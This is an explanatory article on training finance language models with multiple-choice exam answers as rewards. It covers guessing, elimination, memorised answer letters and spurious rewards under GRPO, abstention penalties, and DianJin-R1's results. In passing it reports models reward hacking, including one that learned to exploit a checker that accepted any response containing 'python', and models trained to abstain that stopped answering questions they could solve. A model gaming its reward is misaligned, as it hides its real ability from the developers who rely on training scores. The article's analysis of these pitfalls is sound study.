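# Multiple-choice finance exam questions as a reinforcement-learning reward: guessing, elimination and memorised answers

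## How a finance exam question becomes a training reward

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first learns by predicting text. Many developers then add a stage called reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, the reward. Training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of models for finance often take these tasks from professional exams, including the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams and the Chinese certification exams for bankers, accountants and fund managers. Most of the questions are multiple-choice. The scoring rule rewards an attempt when the model's choice matches the answer key, which lists the option or options the exam's writers count as correct.

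A model that scores higher on such exams after training may have learned more finance, become better at taking multiple-choice exams, or both. Because of how the training works, both kinds of improvement receive the same reward.

### Why developers use exam questions

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 responses per step, or more than five million responses in total. Human graders could not score that many. Developers therefore prefer a verifiable reward, a training reward computed by automatically comparing the final answer with a stored correct answer. For a multiple-choice question, the check compares one letter with another, which takes almost no computation.

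Written answers are harder to score than multiple-choice ones. Machines grade the multiple-choice parts of all three CFA levels, but CFA Institute, which runs the exams, needs qualified charterholders to grade the Level III essays. Callanan, Mbakwe and colleagues (2024), in *Can GPT Models be Financial Analysts?*, left Level III out of their tests of ChatGPT and GPT-4 partly for that reason. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, included it and had another language model grade the essays using a reference answer and a rubric. They acknowledged that such a grader may favour longer answers. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned graders for reasoning tasks because it had observed that they are open to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task better. An answer key seems less open to this than a learned grader.

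### What the exams look like

The CFA programme has three levels. According to CFA Institute's *CFA® Program Level I exam*, the first has 180 free-standing questions, each with three choices, A, B or C. A wrong answer carries no penalty, and the institute advises candidates to answer every question. The rules for writing questions exclude "None of the above" and "cannot determine" as choices. They also require every choice to agree grammatically with the question and numerical choices to run from smallest to largest. Some of these rules remove hints that a shrewd candidate could otherwise use.

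Level II has 88 questions in 22 sets, each based on a case description, and also has no penalty for wrong answers, according to CFA Institute's *CFA® Program Level II exam*. Level III has 44 multiple-choice items and 11 sets of essay questions, again with no penalty, according to CFA Institute's *CFA® Program Level III exam*. The essay part may occasionally ask candidates to choose among more or fewer than three options. A correct number typed into the box in that part earns full credit without a formula or explanation, so human candidates are also sometimes graded by outcome alone. In the mock exams that Patel and colleagues used, every multiple-choice item at every level had three options and one correct answer.

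Researchers mostly have to use mock exams because the institute does not release past papers. Scores on these mock exams have become a common benchmark. In tests by Patel and colleagues, an older ChatGPT model answered about 59% of Level I questions correctly when asked for the answer directly, and Gemini 3.0 Pro answered 97.6% correctly.

The Chinese exams vary more. The main collection is CFLUE, which Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) compiled from 15 kinds of mock qualification exam and described in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on CFLUE*. Their table adds up to 38,636 questions, though a later paper from the same company, Alibaba, gives 38,638. The largest group (6,210) comes from an intermediate exam for economists and the smallest (129) from the actuaries' exam. Others cover banking, futures, insurance, gold trading and the detection of counterfeit money. About 60% of the questions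 have up to six options and one correct answer, another 10% are true-false, and the rest may have several correct options. Every question comes with an explanation by a professional. Zhu, Li and colleagues split the questions at random, with 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. Random answers score about 22% on the test set.

*Financial Knowledge Large Language Model* (Yang, Xu and Qi, 2024) includes a multiple-answer question from the Chinese accountancy exam that asks which of four transactions count as equity-settled share-based payments. The correct answer is A, B and D. If the check requires an exact match, a response of A and B, though partly correct, earns no more than a response of C.

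Three other datasets come up often in this field. FinanceIQ, from the company Du Xiaoman, contains several thousand Chinese multiple-choice finance questions. FinEval uses professional certification questions to test whether a model meets the entry requirements of China's financial industry. FinCorpus, also from Du Xiaoman, is a large collection of Chinese financial text for training models and includes a file of exam questions.

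### One training step

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained DianJin-R1, a Chinese finance model from Alibaba, on multiple-choice questions from CFLUE. A training step on a single question works as follows.

1. The training program gives the model the question and its options.
2. The model samples several rollouts. A rollout is one complete response, reasoning and answer together, and because sampling involves chance the rollouts differ. DianJin-R1 produced eight per question; DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced 16.
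3. A script extracts the answer from a marked place in each rollout.
4. The script compares the answer with the key. An exact match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. This is the accuracy reward.
5. The training algorithm turns the rewards into an update of the model.

The algorithm in the last step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It scores each rollout against the average of the other attempts at the same question. For a group of *G* rollouts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, rollout *i* has the advantage

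$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. Earlier methods trained a second network to estimate how well the model ought to do on each question. GRPO needs no such network, which saves computing power, as *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) explains. Two brakes keep the update small: a cap on how far one step can reward a change in a response's probability, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

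When rewards are only 1 or 0, the formula depends only on *p*, the share of rollouts that are correct. A correct rollout has an advantage of √((1−*p*)/*p*), and a wrong one has −√(*p*/(1−*p*)). If one rollout in eight matches the key, it gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so a rare correct answer gets a large advantage however the model reached it. If seven match, the advantages are +0.38 for each correct rollout and −2.65 for the wrong one.

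If all rollouts match, or none does, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the accuracy reward on that question. *RePO* (2025) describes this as a particular problem when tasks are too easy or too hard. Multiple-choice questions reduce the problem on hard questions, but they do so by rewarding lucky guesses. If a question is far beyond the model's ability, eight free-form answers would probably all be wrong and the model would not change. With three options, some of the eight will probably match by luck, and the update will favour those.

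A second reward, for format, usually accompanies the first. In DianJin-R1, a rollout scores 1 for format if it contains exactly one reasoning segment and one answer segment, each inside its own tags, with no text outside them. Without this reward, the script in the third step might not find the answer. DeepSeek-AI added the two rewards with equal weight, so a well-formatted wrong answer scores 1 and a well-formatted right answer scores 2. Once every rollout has the correct layout, the format point raises the group mean by the same amount and cancels out, so only the answer makes a difference. The format reward requires the model to write some reasoning but puts no condition on what the reasoning contains.

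### What the reward registers

A made-up question in the CFA style makes this concrete:

> A three-year bond with a 5% annual coupon, face value 100 and a 6% yield is priced closest to:
>
> A. 97.33
> B. 100.00
> C. 102.78

The bond pays 5 after one year, 5 after two and 105 after three. Discounting each payment at 6% gives 4.72 + 4.45 + 88.16 = 97.33, so the correct answer is A. The two wrong options, called distractors, match recognisable mistakes. A candidate who assumes bonds always sell at face value will choose B, and one who reverses the gap between coupon and yield, discounting at 4% instead of 6%, will choose C.

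Suppose a model produces the following eight rollouts, all in the correct layout. Four match the key, so the accuracy reward has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5.

| Content of the rollout | Answer | Accuracy reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts the three payments at 6% and gets 97.33 | A | 1 | +1 |
| Notes that a yield above the coupon means a price below 100, and that only one option is below 100 | A | 1 | +1 |
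| Writes a few vague sentences about bonds and picks a letter | A | 1 | +1 |
| Repeats the answer from a copy of the question in its earlier training text | A | 1 | +1 |
| Discounts at 4% | C | 0 | −1 |
| Assumes that bonds sell at face value | B | 0 | −1 |
| Writes a few vague sentences about bonds and picks a letter | B | 0 | −1 |
| Discounts correctly, gets 97.33, then writes the wrong letter | C | 0 | −1 |

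The four successful rollouts all receive the same advantage, and GRPO applies it to every token (a word or piece of a word) in each rollout, as *DeepSeekMath* specifies for rewards of this kind. Training therefore makes the vague sentences in the third row more likely, along with the letter that followed them, and makes the sound calculation in the last row less likely. Over many questions, training should still favour good reasoning, because it leads to the right letter more often than vague reasoning does. How strongly it does so depends on how often the weaker methods also succeed.

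The last row describes a realistic case. Callanan and colleagues examined the Level I questions that ChatGPT got right when it answered directly and wrong when it reasoned step by step. In 19% of those cases, the reasoning was entirely correct but the model still chose the wrong option; for GPT-4 the figure was 10.7%. When Zhu and colleagues tested models on CFLUE, they also found many explanations that did not fit their answers. Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may well be more consistent, but the check ignores the reasoning whichever model it scores. *DRA-GRPO* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning, treats this as a failing of the whole field, which rewards matching outcomes and largely ignores whether the reasoning was valid.

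Training can check a model's reasoning as well as its answer. Before the reinforcement-learning stage of DianJin-R1's training, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o compare worked solutions with the professional explanations in CFLUE, and kept only the solutions that agreed as worked examples. The reinforcement-learning stage dropped that comparison and used only the answer.

### Four routes to the right letter

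The first four rows of the table stand for four routes to a reward, and real responses often mix them.

Developers want the model to answer from knowledge, which means understanding the question, recalling the relevant rule or formula, and applying it correctly. A model that does this would reach 97.33 without seeing the options, and could also price a four-year bond.

A model can guess using only the list of options. With three choices, a uniform random guess is right one time in three. A wrong answer and a refusal both earn an accuracy reward of 0, so the model has no reason to abstain. It may also favour a certain letter or the middle value, and training will strengthen that habit whenever it matches the answer key.

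Elimination means reaching the answer by ruling out implausible options without solving the question. The bond question is highly vulnerable to this because anyone who remembers that a yield above the coupon pushes the price below face value can discard B and C without calculating anything. That rule is financial knowledge, so the line between elimination and knowledge is hard to draw. But the rule identifies the answer only because neither of the other options is below face value. If they were 96.10 and 98.20, it would eliminate neither.

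Test-takers can sometimes eliminate options without knowing any finance. One CFLUE question that Zhu and colleagues print as a sample is about the legal effect of registering a copyright. Three of the options describe registration as a condition for the copyright to exist, to be transferred or to be licensed, while the fourth calls it "preliminary evidence". The fourth is correct, and a reader who knows no copyright law may pick it because it differs from the others.

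A model can also earn the reward by remembering the question. If the bond question or a near copy was in the text the model was first trained on, the model may have memorised either the letter A or the figure 97.33. Shuffling the options makes a memorised letter unreliable but doesn't stop the model from recognising the figure, so CFLUE's makers both shuffled the options and had GPT-4 reword the questions. A model can also memorise answers during reinforcement learning. DianJin-R1 went through its training questions five times, which is enough for a model to begin associating particular questions with particular letters. Developers guard against this by testing on questions they kept out of training, which works only to the extent that the two sets differ.

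A higher exam score could come from any of these routes, or from the model using the knowledge and skills it already has more reliably. In mathematics, *DeepSeekMath* reports that after reinforcement learning, the majority vote over several samples from its 7-billion-parameter model was correct more often, but the share of problems that at least one sample got right did not increase. The paper tentatively suggests that correct responses became more frequent while the underlying ability stayed much the same. Checking whether at least one sample is right is of little help with three-option questions, because a model that guesses repeatedly will eventually pick the correct letter.

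The evidence therefore needs to show how much of a gain in exam scores comes from financial knowledge. That part of the gain would remain if the answer options were changed or removed, if the question were new, or if the task were not an exam.

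## What guessing and elimination earn in theory

Simple probability gives a first idea of how much of an exam score can come from guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and picks at random among *n* options on the rest. It gets all of the known questions right and one in *n* of the others, so its expected score is

$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{n}$$

A model that reliably gets 40% of the questions right and guesses at random on the rest will score, on average, 60% on an exam with three options per question, 55% with four options and 46% with ten. In the three-option exam, 20 of those 60 points come from lucky guesses. A verifiable reward is the same for every correct letter, so a third of the model's training rewards are for lucky guesses. The share is 27% with four options and 13% with ten.

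The chance level depends on the kind of question. On a true-false item it is 50%. On an item with several correct answers and an exact-match rule, a guesser has to choose the whole combination. If the instructions say that at least two of four options are correct, there are 11 possible combinations (six pairs, four triples and one set of four), so the chance level is 9%. Partial knowledge improves the odds. On the accountancy question about share-based payments, where the key is A, B and D, a model that correctly identifies A and B and guesses about C and D has a 25% chance of a correct answer.

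These figures agree with the 22% that random answers score on the test set of CFLUE, the Chinese exam collection. If an exam is 60% single-answer questions with four options, 10% true-false questions and 30% multiple-answer questions with four options, random answers should be right about 23% of the time.

### The correction for guessing

The formula also works in reverse. A model that guesses among *n* options will, on average, give *n* − 1 wrong answers for every lucky one. The wrong answers are visible in the results, so dividing their share by *n* − 1 gives an estimate of the lucky ones. Subtracting that from the score leaves

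$$k = p - \frac{1-p}{n-1} = \frac{np-1}{n-1}$$

Examiners call this the correction for guessing. In tests by Patel and colleagues, an older ChatGPT model scored 59% on CFA Level I questions, which the correction lowers to about 39%. It lowers Gemini 3.0 Pro's 97.6% only to 96.4%. Blind guessing can therefore explain a good deal of weaker models' scores on the CFA exams, but very little of the strongest models' scores.

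The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea, which is rarely true. Suppose the model that knows 40% of the answers to a three-option exam learns in training to recognise one implausible option in every question it cannot solve. It now guesses between two options instead of three. Its raw score rises from 60% to 70%, and its corrected score rises even more, from 40% to 55%, although it cannot solve any more questions than before.

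The correction can also underestimate knowledge. Good distractors match common mistakes, and a model that makes those mistakes will do worse than chance on the unknown questions. If it gets only 20% of them right, it scores 52% overall, and the correction puts its knowledge at 28% when the true figure is 40%.

### Lucky guesses in GRPO

GRPO learns from a question only when some rollouts match the key and others don't. On a question that the model cannot solve at all, luck decides whether this happens. If each of eight rollouts has a chance *q* of a lucky match, the probability that the group contains both right and wrong answers is

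$$1 - q^8 - (1-q)^8$$

| Question the model cannot solve | Chance of a lucky match | Groups of eight that produce an update |
|---|---|---|
| True-false | 50% | 99% |
| Three options | 33% | 96% |
| Four options | 25% | 90% |
| Ten options | 10% | 57% |
| At least two of four options, exact match | 9% | 53% |
| Open-ended, with a 1% chance of a lucky answer | 1% | 8% |

Out of 1,000 questions that are too hard for the model, about 960 will change the model if they have three options, compared with about 80 if it has to write the answer itself.

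With three options, guessing most often produces two or three correct letters in eight rollouts. If three are correct, each of those rollouts gets an advantage of √(5/3) = +1.29, and each of the other five gets −√(3/5) = −0.77. The advantages are the same if the model reaches those three correct answers by sound reasoning.

### What these updates teach

The effect of such an update depends on which features of a response correlate with the reward. Most of the reasoning text in a blind guess has no connection with the letter at its end. The phrase "given current market conditions" may be reinforced because it appears in two lucky rollouts in one group, then discouraged because it appears in unlucky ones in the next. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, prove that when a fair coin decides every reward, the average advantage of a rollout under GRPO is zero. The same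 holds when the chance of reward is one in three, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero and every rollout is equally likely to be rewarded. Over many questions, the updates to this unrelated text are noise that averages out.

The noise may still have side effects. Chen and colleagues show that with random rewards, the cap on how far one training step can raise a response's probability makes the model's outputs less varied. Researchers disagree about whether random rewards can also raise scores. Chen and colleagues found gains on a mathematics benchmark in several model families, while other researchers they cite found none or attributed the gains to benchmark questions the model had already seen.

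Training reinforces the letter itself, because the key never changes. Every time the bond question comes up, the rollouts that end in A receive a positive advantage and those that end in B or C receive a negative one, so the effects do not average out. Over repeated passes, as in DianJin-R1's training, this amounts to memorising the answer. Once all eight rollouts end in A, the question stops changing the model, which gets full marks on it but still cannot price a bond. The correction for guessing does not detect this, since a model that has memorised every answer makes no mistakes.

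Training also reinforces any habit that helps a model pick the correct option without knowing the answer. Suppose the longest option in a question bank is correct 45% of the time, rather than the 33% expected by chance. Across the bank, rollouts that pick the longest option will then earn more reward on average than rollouts that pick at random. A model that knows 40% of the answers and uses this habit for the rest will score 67% instead of 60%. A test on held-out questions can expose memorised answers, but it does not expose this habit if the questions come from the same bank. CFLUE's random split, for example, probably leaves any such pattern in both the training set and the test set.

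### Elimination on the bond question

A model can always get the three-year bond question (5% coupon, 6% yield, options 97.33, 100.00 and 102.78) right if it knows only that a yield above the coupon means a price below 100. If four of its rollouts apply this rule and the other four discount the payments correctly, all eight receive the same reward. Every advantage is then zero, so training on these rollouts does not push the model towards doing the calculation.

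If the distractors are instead 98.17 and 96.53, all three options are below 100 and the rule eliminates none of them. A model that knows only the rule has to guess, with a one-in-three chance of being right. The two distractors are the prices of a two-year and a four-year bond with the same coupon and yield, so a candidate who counts one payment too few or too many will get one of them.

With these options, the four rollouts that calculate are still right, and perhaps one of the four that rely on the rule is right by luck, so five of the eight match the key. Each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. The average is therefore +0.77 for the rollouts that calculate and −0.77 for those that rely on the rule. The question, the bond and the correct price are unchanged, but the reward now favours calculation.

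Even with these options, a model can choose the correct price without discounting. The bond pays one point less interest per year than the market does, for three years, so its price should be roughly 100 − 3 = 97, which is slightly closer to 97.33 than to 96.53. A model that reasons this way does understand why the bond sells below its face value, and most teachers would give it some credit. Numerical order also puts the correct price in the middle, which helps any model that favours the middle value. Replacing 98.17 with the five-year price of 95.79 would move the correct answer to the end.

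### Spurious rewards

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, put guessing and elimination into one formula. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They call a reward spurious when the model picks the correct option despite flawed reasoning. The probability of a spurious reward is the probability that the reasoning is flawed, multiplied by the probability that flawed reasoning nevertheless ends at the correct option. They model the second of these as

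$$(1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of random guessing, and *s* is the model's systematic preference for the correct option over the distractors when its reasoning is flawed. Weak distractors make *s* large. In CFLUE's copyright question, one option stands out from the other three, so *s* is probably high even for a model that knows no copyright law. When λ is 1, the formula reduces to 1/*n*, as in the guessing formula.

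In a hypothetical example, 60% of the rollouts on a three-option question contain flawed reasoning, and λ is 0.5. With weak distractors and *s* = 0.9, 37% of all rollouts earn a spurious reward. With strong distractors and *s* = 0.2, 16% do. Adding seven equally weak options to the weak-distractor question leaves *s* at 0.9, and 30% of rollouts still earn a spurious reward. Extra options reduce the guessing term, but they lower the preference only if some of them are tempting. In samples that Guo and colleagues checked, about a quarter of responses earned a spurious reward before they changed the options, and about a tenth did afterwards.

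To use the formula, someone has to classify reasoning as valid or flawed, and elimination is sometimes hard to classify. Guo and colleagues treat it as a shortcut, but the below-100 argument about the bond is logically valid, so a strict logician would not call the resulting reward spurious. Any measured rate of spurious rewards therefore depends partly on how the person or model classifying the reasoning treats such arguments.

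### A lucky guess as an error of the checker

Other researchers describe the same problem as an error in the verifier, the program that compares the answer with the key. A false positive is a reward for a response that did not deserve one. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that a lucky guess is a false positive if the designer wants to reward valid reasoning, but not if the designer only wants to reward a correct final answer.

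Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the verifier as a noisy channel. It wrongly accepts a bad response with probability ρ₀ and wrongly rejects a good one with probability ρ₁. If *R** is the reward that the response deserves and *R̃* the one that it gets, the average of *R̃* is

$$(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,R^* + \rho_0$$

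The model was meant for faulty checkers of mathematical answers, but it also covers multiple-choice guessing. If a response deserves the reward only when it rests on knowledge, a guess among *n* options earns an undeserved reward with probability ρ₀ = 1/*n*, and ρ₁ = 0 if a model that knows the answer always picks the right letter. A model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest then earns the reward with average probability *k*(1 − 1/*n*) + 1/*n*, which is the guessing formula in another form.

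The factor 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ measures how clearly the reward separates deserving from undeserving responses. Gupta and Joshi report that it scales the learning signal when training subtracts the group mean, and that dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor. For blind guesses, 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ equals 1 − 1/*n*, which is two thirds with three options and nine tenths with ten. It is zero for rollouts that apply the below-100 rule to the original bond question, because they always pick the correct option.

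According to the same survey, whether the model can learn to cause a reward error matters more than how often the error occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning down. In one experiment it covers, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and the model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In another, the checker accepted any response that contained the word "python". The model learned to exploit this and answered 0.6% of questions correctly, compared with 85.6% after clean training.

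A lucky guess can be a random reward error or one that the model learns to cause. When the model guesses blindly on a question it sees only once, nothing in the response can indicate which letter will be rewarded, so the error is random. If the question is repeated, the model can learn to give the rewarded letter. It can also learn habits that cause errors on new questions, such as choosing the longest option. The channel model of Cai and colleagues assumes that errors do not depend on the content of the response, so it covers blind guesses on new questions but not memorised letters or elimination.

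### Negative marking

Exam boards that want to discourage guessing often deduct marks for wrong answers. The usual deduction is 1/(*n* − 1), one of several schemes from educational testing that *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applies to language models. A blind guess then has an expected value of

$$\frac{1}{n} - \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1} = 0$$

With three options, the deduction is half a mark. The total mark for an exam is the number of right answers minus 1/(*n* − 1) times the number of wrong ones, which is the same correction for guessing. The channel model gives the same marks. Cai and colleagues derive a corrected reward, (*R̃* − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁), whose average is the reward the response deserved. With ρ₀ = 1/*n* and ρ₁ = 0, this reward is 1 for a right answer and −1/(*n* − 1) for a wrong one.

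Using these values as the training reward makes no difference in GRPO, because its normalisation cancels them out. Let a right answer earn *a* and a wrong one *b*, with *a* larger than *b*, and let a share *p* of the group be right. The group mean is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, so a right answer lies (1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*) above it. The standard deviation is (*a* − *b*)√(*p*(1 − *p*)). GRPO divides the first by the second, which removes *a* and *b* and leaves √((1 − *p*)/*p*), the same advantage as with rewards of 1 and 0. With three right answers in eight, the advantages are +1.29 and −0.77 whether a wrong answer loses nothing, half a mark or a hundred marks. He, He and colleagues (2026) give this derivation in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. Cai and colleagues warn of the same cancellation and apply their correction later in the algorithm to avoid it.

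Removing the division would not make the penalty discourage guessing either. A larger gap between the two rewards would then produce larger updates in the same direction, much like a higher learning rate. A model that must choose a letter has no alternative to guessing when it doesn't know the answer, so a penalty can change its behaviour only if abstaining is a third possible outcome with its own reward.

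### Rewarding abstention

Suppose that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs λ (from here on the size of the penalty, no longer the weight of guessing) and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that is right with probability *c* can expect *c* − λ(1 − *c*) from answering. This is positive when *c* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, set λ/(1 + λ) equal to *t* and solve for the penalty:

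$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes that test instructions state both the threshold and the penalty. The table below shows how different penalties affect a three-option question.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Expected reward, blind guess | Expected reward after ruling out one option |
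|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.33 | +0.50 |
| 1/2 | 33% | 0 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.67 | −1.00 |

The traditional deduction of half a mark gives a blind guess an expected score of zero, so a model that can rule out even one option should still answer. Only a penalty above 1 would discourage it from guessing between the remaining two. No penalty discourages a model that rules out both distractors on the original bond question or remembers the answer, because it is certain to be right.

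The traditional deduction for wrong answers seems to change little when models are being tested rather than trained. *Check The Scoreboard* compared 31 models on three general benchmarks and found that negative marking ranked them in much the same order as ordinary scoring. Strong GPT-5 models rarely abstained. Elimination scoring changed the order more. Under this scheme, the model names the options it believes are wrong and gets credit for each distractor, or nothing if it strikes out the correct answer. A model that can rule out one of two distractors earns half a mark, so the score reflects partial knowledge. Such a reward has more than two values, and GRPO's normalisation would not erase the differences in every group.

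Several teams have trained models with a separate reward for abstaining. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. With a two-valued reward, which treated abstentions and wrong answers the same, abstention soon fell almost to zero, as the theory predicts. On CRAG, a set of factual questions, the three-valued reward cut the share of wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with access to retrieved documents. The model trained with the two-valued reward gave more correct answers (60.3% against 56.6%), so it would have scored higher on an exam that didn't penalise wrong answers.

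Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a professional exam in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They took four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams, added "I Don't Know" as a fifth choice, and trained with GRPO using eight rollouts per question. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one −1, and abstaining *r*, which they varied. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's confidence in its answer exceeds (1 + *r*)/2.

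| Qwen-3-4B | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, no option to abstain | none | 67.5% | 32.5% | none |
| *r* = −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| *r* = −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| *r* = 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| *r* = 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

At *r* = −0.5 the required confidence equals the chance level for four options, and the model never abstains. At *r* = 0.3 it declines 41% of the questions and is right on 82% of those it answers, but it also gives up 19.5 points' worth of correct answers. The correction for guessing puts the lucky answers before training at 32.5/3, or about 11 points. That is less than the loss, so the model must also have declined questions on which it knew something. The test set had only about 100 questions, so most of these figures have a margin of error of nearly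 ten points either way, but the rise in abstention at the top reward is far larger than that.

A smaller model in the same study, Granite-3.3-2B, abstained on 78% of questions at *r* = 0 and on all of them at *r* = 0.3. One cause of this kind of collapse is that when a GRPO group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions always receive the positive advantage, whatever the size of the penalty. *KARL* (2026), which studies the problem on factual questions, found that most of the groups that teach abstention are of this kind. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when answers have become rare. A group of eight then contains at most one answer, whose advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. These values don't depend on the penalty the designer chose, so the model behaves as if the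 penalty were 1, and a designer who wanted a threshold of 80% would get 50%. In the paper's experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training stopped the model from answering questions that it could still solve within ten steps.

He and colleagues kept the penalty effective by dropping the division by the standard deviation. They stated a confidence target, *t*, in each prompt and drew it at random during training. They set the penalty to *t*/(1 − *t*), with a scaling factor to keep high targets from dominating. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. As the target in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. When they restored the division, the model abstained at almost the same rate whatever the target.

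Che and colleagues prefer to remove abstention from training. Their model answers every question and states its confidence, and its reward is higher when that confidence matches its actual chance of being right. The user then decides which answers to discard. On an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, like the CFA's, such a model could keep guessing, and its stated confidence would show which answers were guesses.

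## Finance models rewarded for choosing the right option

DianJin-R1, from Alibaba Cloud, is the clearest published case of a finance model rewarded for picking the letter in the answer key. Its developers started with two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They first used supervised training to teach the models to reproduce worked solutions, then used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, to reward them for matching the key on exam questions from CFLUE. The developers published the 7B model's scores before and after the second stage, so readers can see what the reward for correct letters added.

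### Sorting the exam questions

Zhu and colleagues started with CFLUE's 38,638 multiple-choice questions and removed those shorter than 15 tokens, those that every model in a group of small models answered correctly, and those that GPT-4o judged ambiguous. An easy question could pass the second filter if just one weak model got it wrong. The filters probably removed only a small share of the questions. At least 30,768 remained, and CFLUE has only about 34,800 outside its test set, so the filters removed at most 12% if no test questions were used for training.

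DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, then tried to solve each question. GPT-4o checked whether the answer matched the key and whether the reasoning agreed with the professional explanation that comes with the question. If either check failed, DeepSeek-R1 tried again, up to three attempts in total. Solutions that passed both checks became worked examples for the supervised stage. Questions without a passing solution went into a set of hard cases.

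GPT-4o also rewrote each of the selected questions in open-ended form, with a short standard answer and no options. These versions went through the same procedure. The supervised stage used 26,672 multiple-choice and 5,045 open-ended examples from CFLUE. It also used 4,851 examples from FinQA, a set of English questions that require calculations from company reports, and 1,800 customer-service dialogues in which the model had to decide whether the agent broke compliance rules. About seven in ten examples were multiple-choice exam questions.

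The reinforcement-learning stage used 4,096 multiple-choice questions from CFLUE and nothing else. The model attempted each question 40 times, eight in each of five passes through the data, and produced about 164,000 rollouts in total. Each rollout was scored for format and accuracy.

### Why hard questions bring more lucky rewards

According to the paper's main text, the 4,096 questions came from the hard cases, on which DeepSeek-R1 had failed three times to give the right answer with reasoning that matched the explanation. A footnote instead names the set with accepted solutions, but the paper's data table lists no worked reasoning for these questions, which fits the hard cases better.

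Developers have a good reason to choose hard questions, since questions that every rollout gets right waste computation. But DeepSeek-R1 scores 86.6% on CFLUE's test set, while the 7B model scored 75.5% after its supervised stage. Questions that DeepSeek-R1 gets wrong three times will usually be too hard for the 7B model as well, so more of its rewards on them will come from lucky guesses.

The guessing formula implies that a model that can answer 67% of four-option questions and guesses the rest gets 11% of its rewards by luck. If it can answer only 10%, luck accounts for 69%. Questions with several correct options would lower the share due to luck, because a blind guess rarely matches the exact combination. Many of the 4,096 questions may be of this kind, since the reference answers average 2.15 tokens and a single letter normally takes one.

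The selection rule also includes questions that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly but with reasoning that disagreed with the explanation. Some of that reasoning may have been a valid alternative, but some was probably a wrong argument that happened to end at the right letter. A rollout that repeats such an argument during reinforcement learning earns the full reward.

Questions with wrong answer keys are also likely to be overrepresented among the hard cases, because a model that solves one correctly will not match its key. Suppose 2% of the keys are wrong, or 20 in every 1,000 questions. The 4,096 hard cases are 13% of the surviving questions, or 133 in every 1,000. If DeepSeek-R1 fails to match 19 of the 20 wrong keys, those 19 questions make up 14% of the hard cases, seven times the assumed 2% rate. The true error rate could be lower, particularly if GPT-4o's ambiguity filter caught some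 of the faulty questions.

When a question's answer key is wrong, GRPO trains the model towards the wrong answer. If seven of eight rollouts solve the question correctly and one mistakenly chooses the option in the key, the mistaken rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and each correct one gets −0.38.

### What the second stage changed

The table shows the 7B model's scores before and after reinforcement learning. The last column gives a 95% margin of error for the change, calculated from the number of questions as if the two scores came from independent samples.

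| Test | Questions | Supervised stage only | With reinforcement learning | Change | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFLUE | 3,864 | 75.48% | 80.32% | +4.84 | ±1.8 |
| FinQA | 1,147 | 80.28% | 77.72% | −2.56 | ±3.3 |
| Compliance check | 200 | 93.0% | 94.5% | +1.5 | ±4.7 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 74.87% | 76.60% | +1.73 | ±5.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 198 | 34.85% | 37.54% | +2.69 | ±9.5 |

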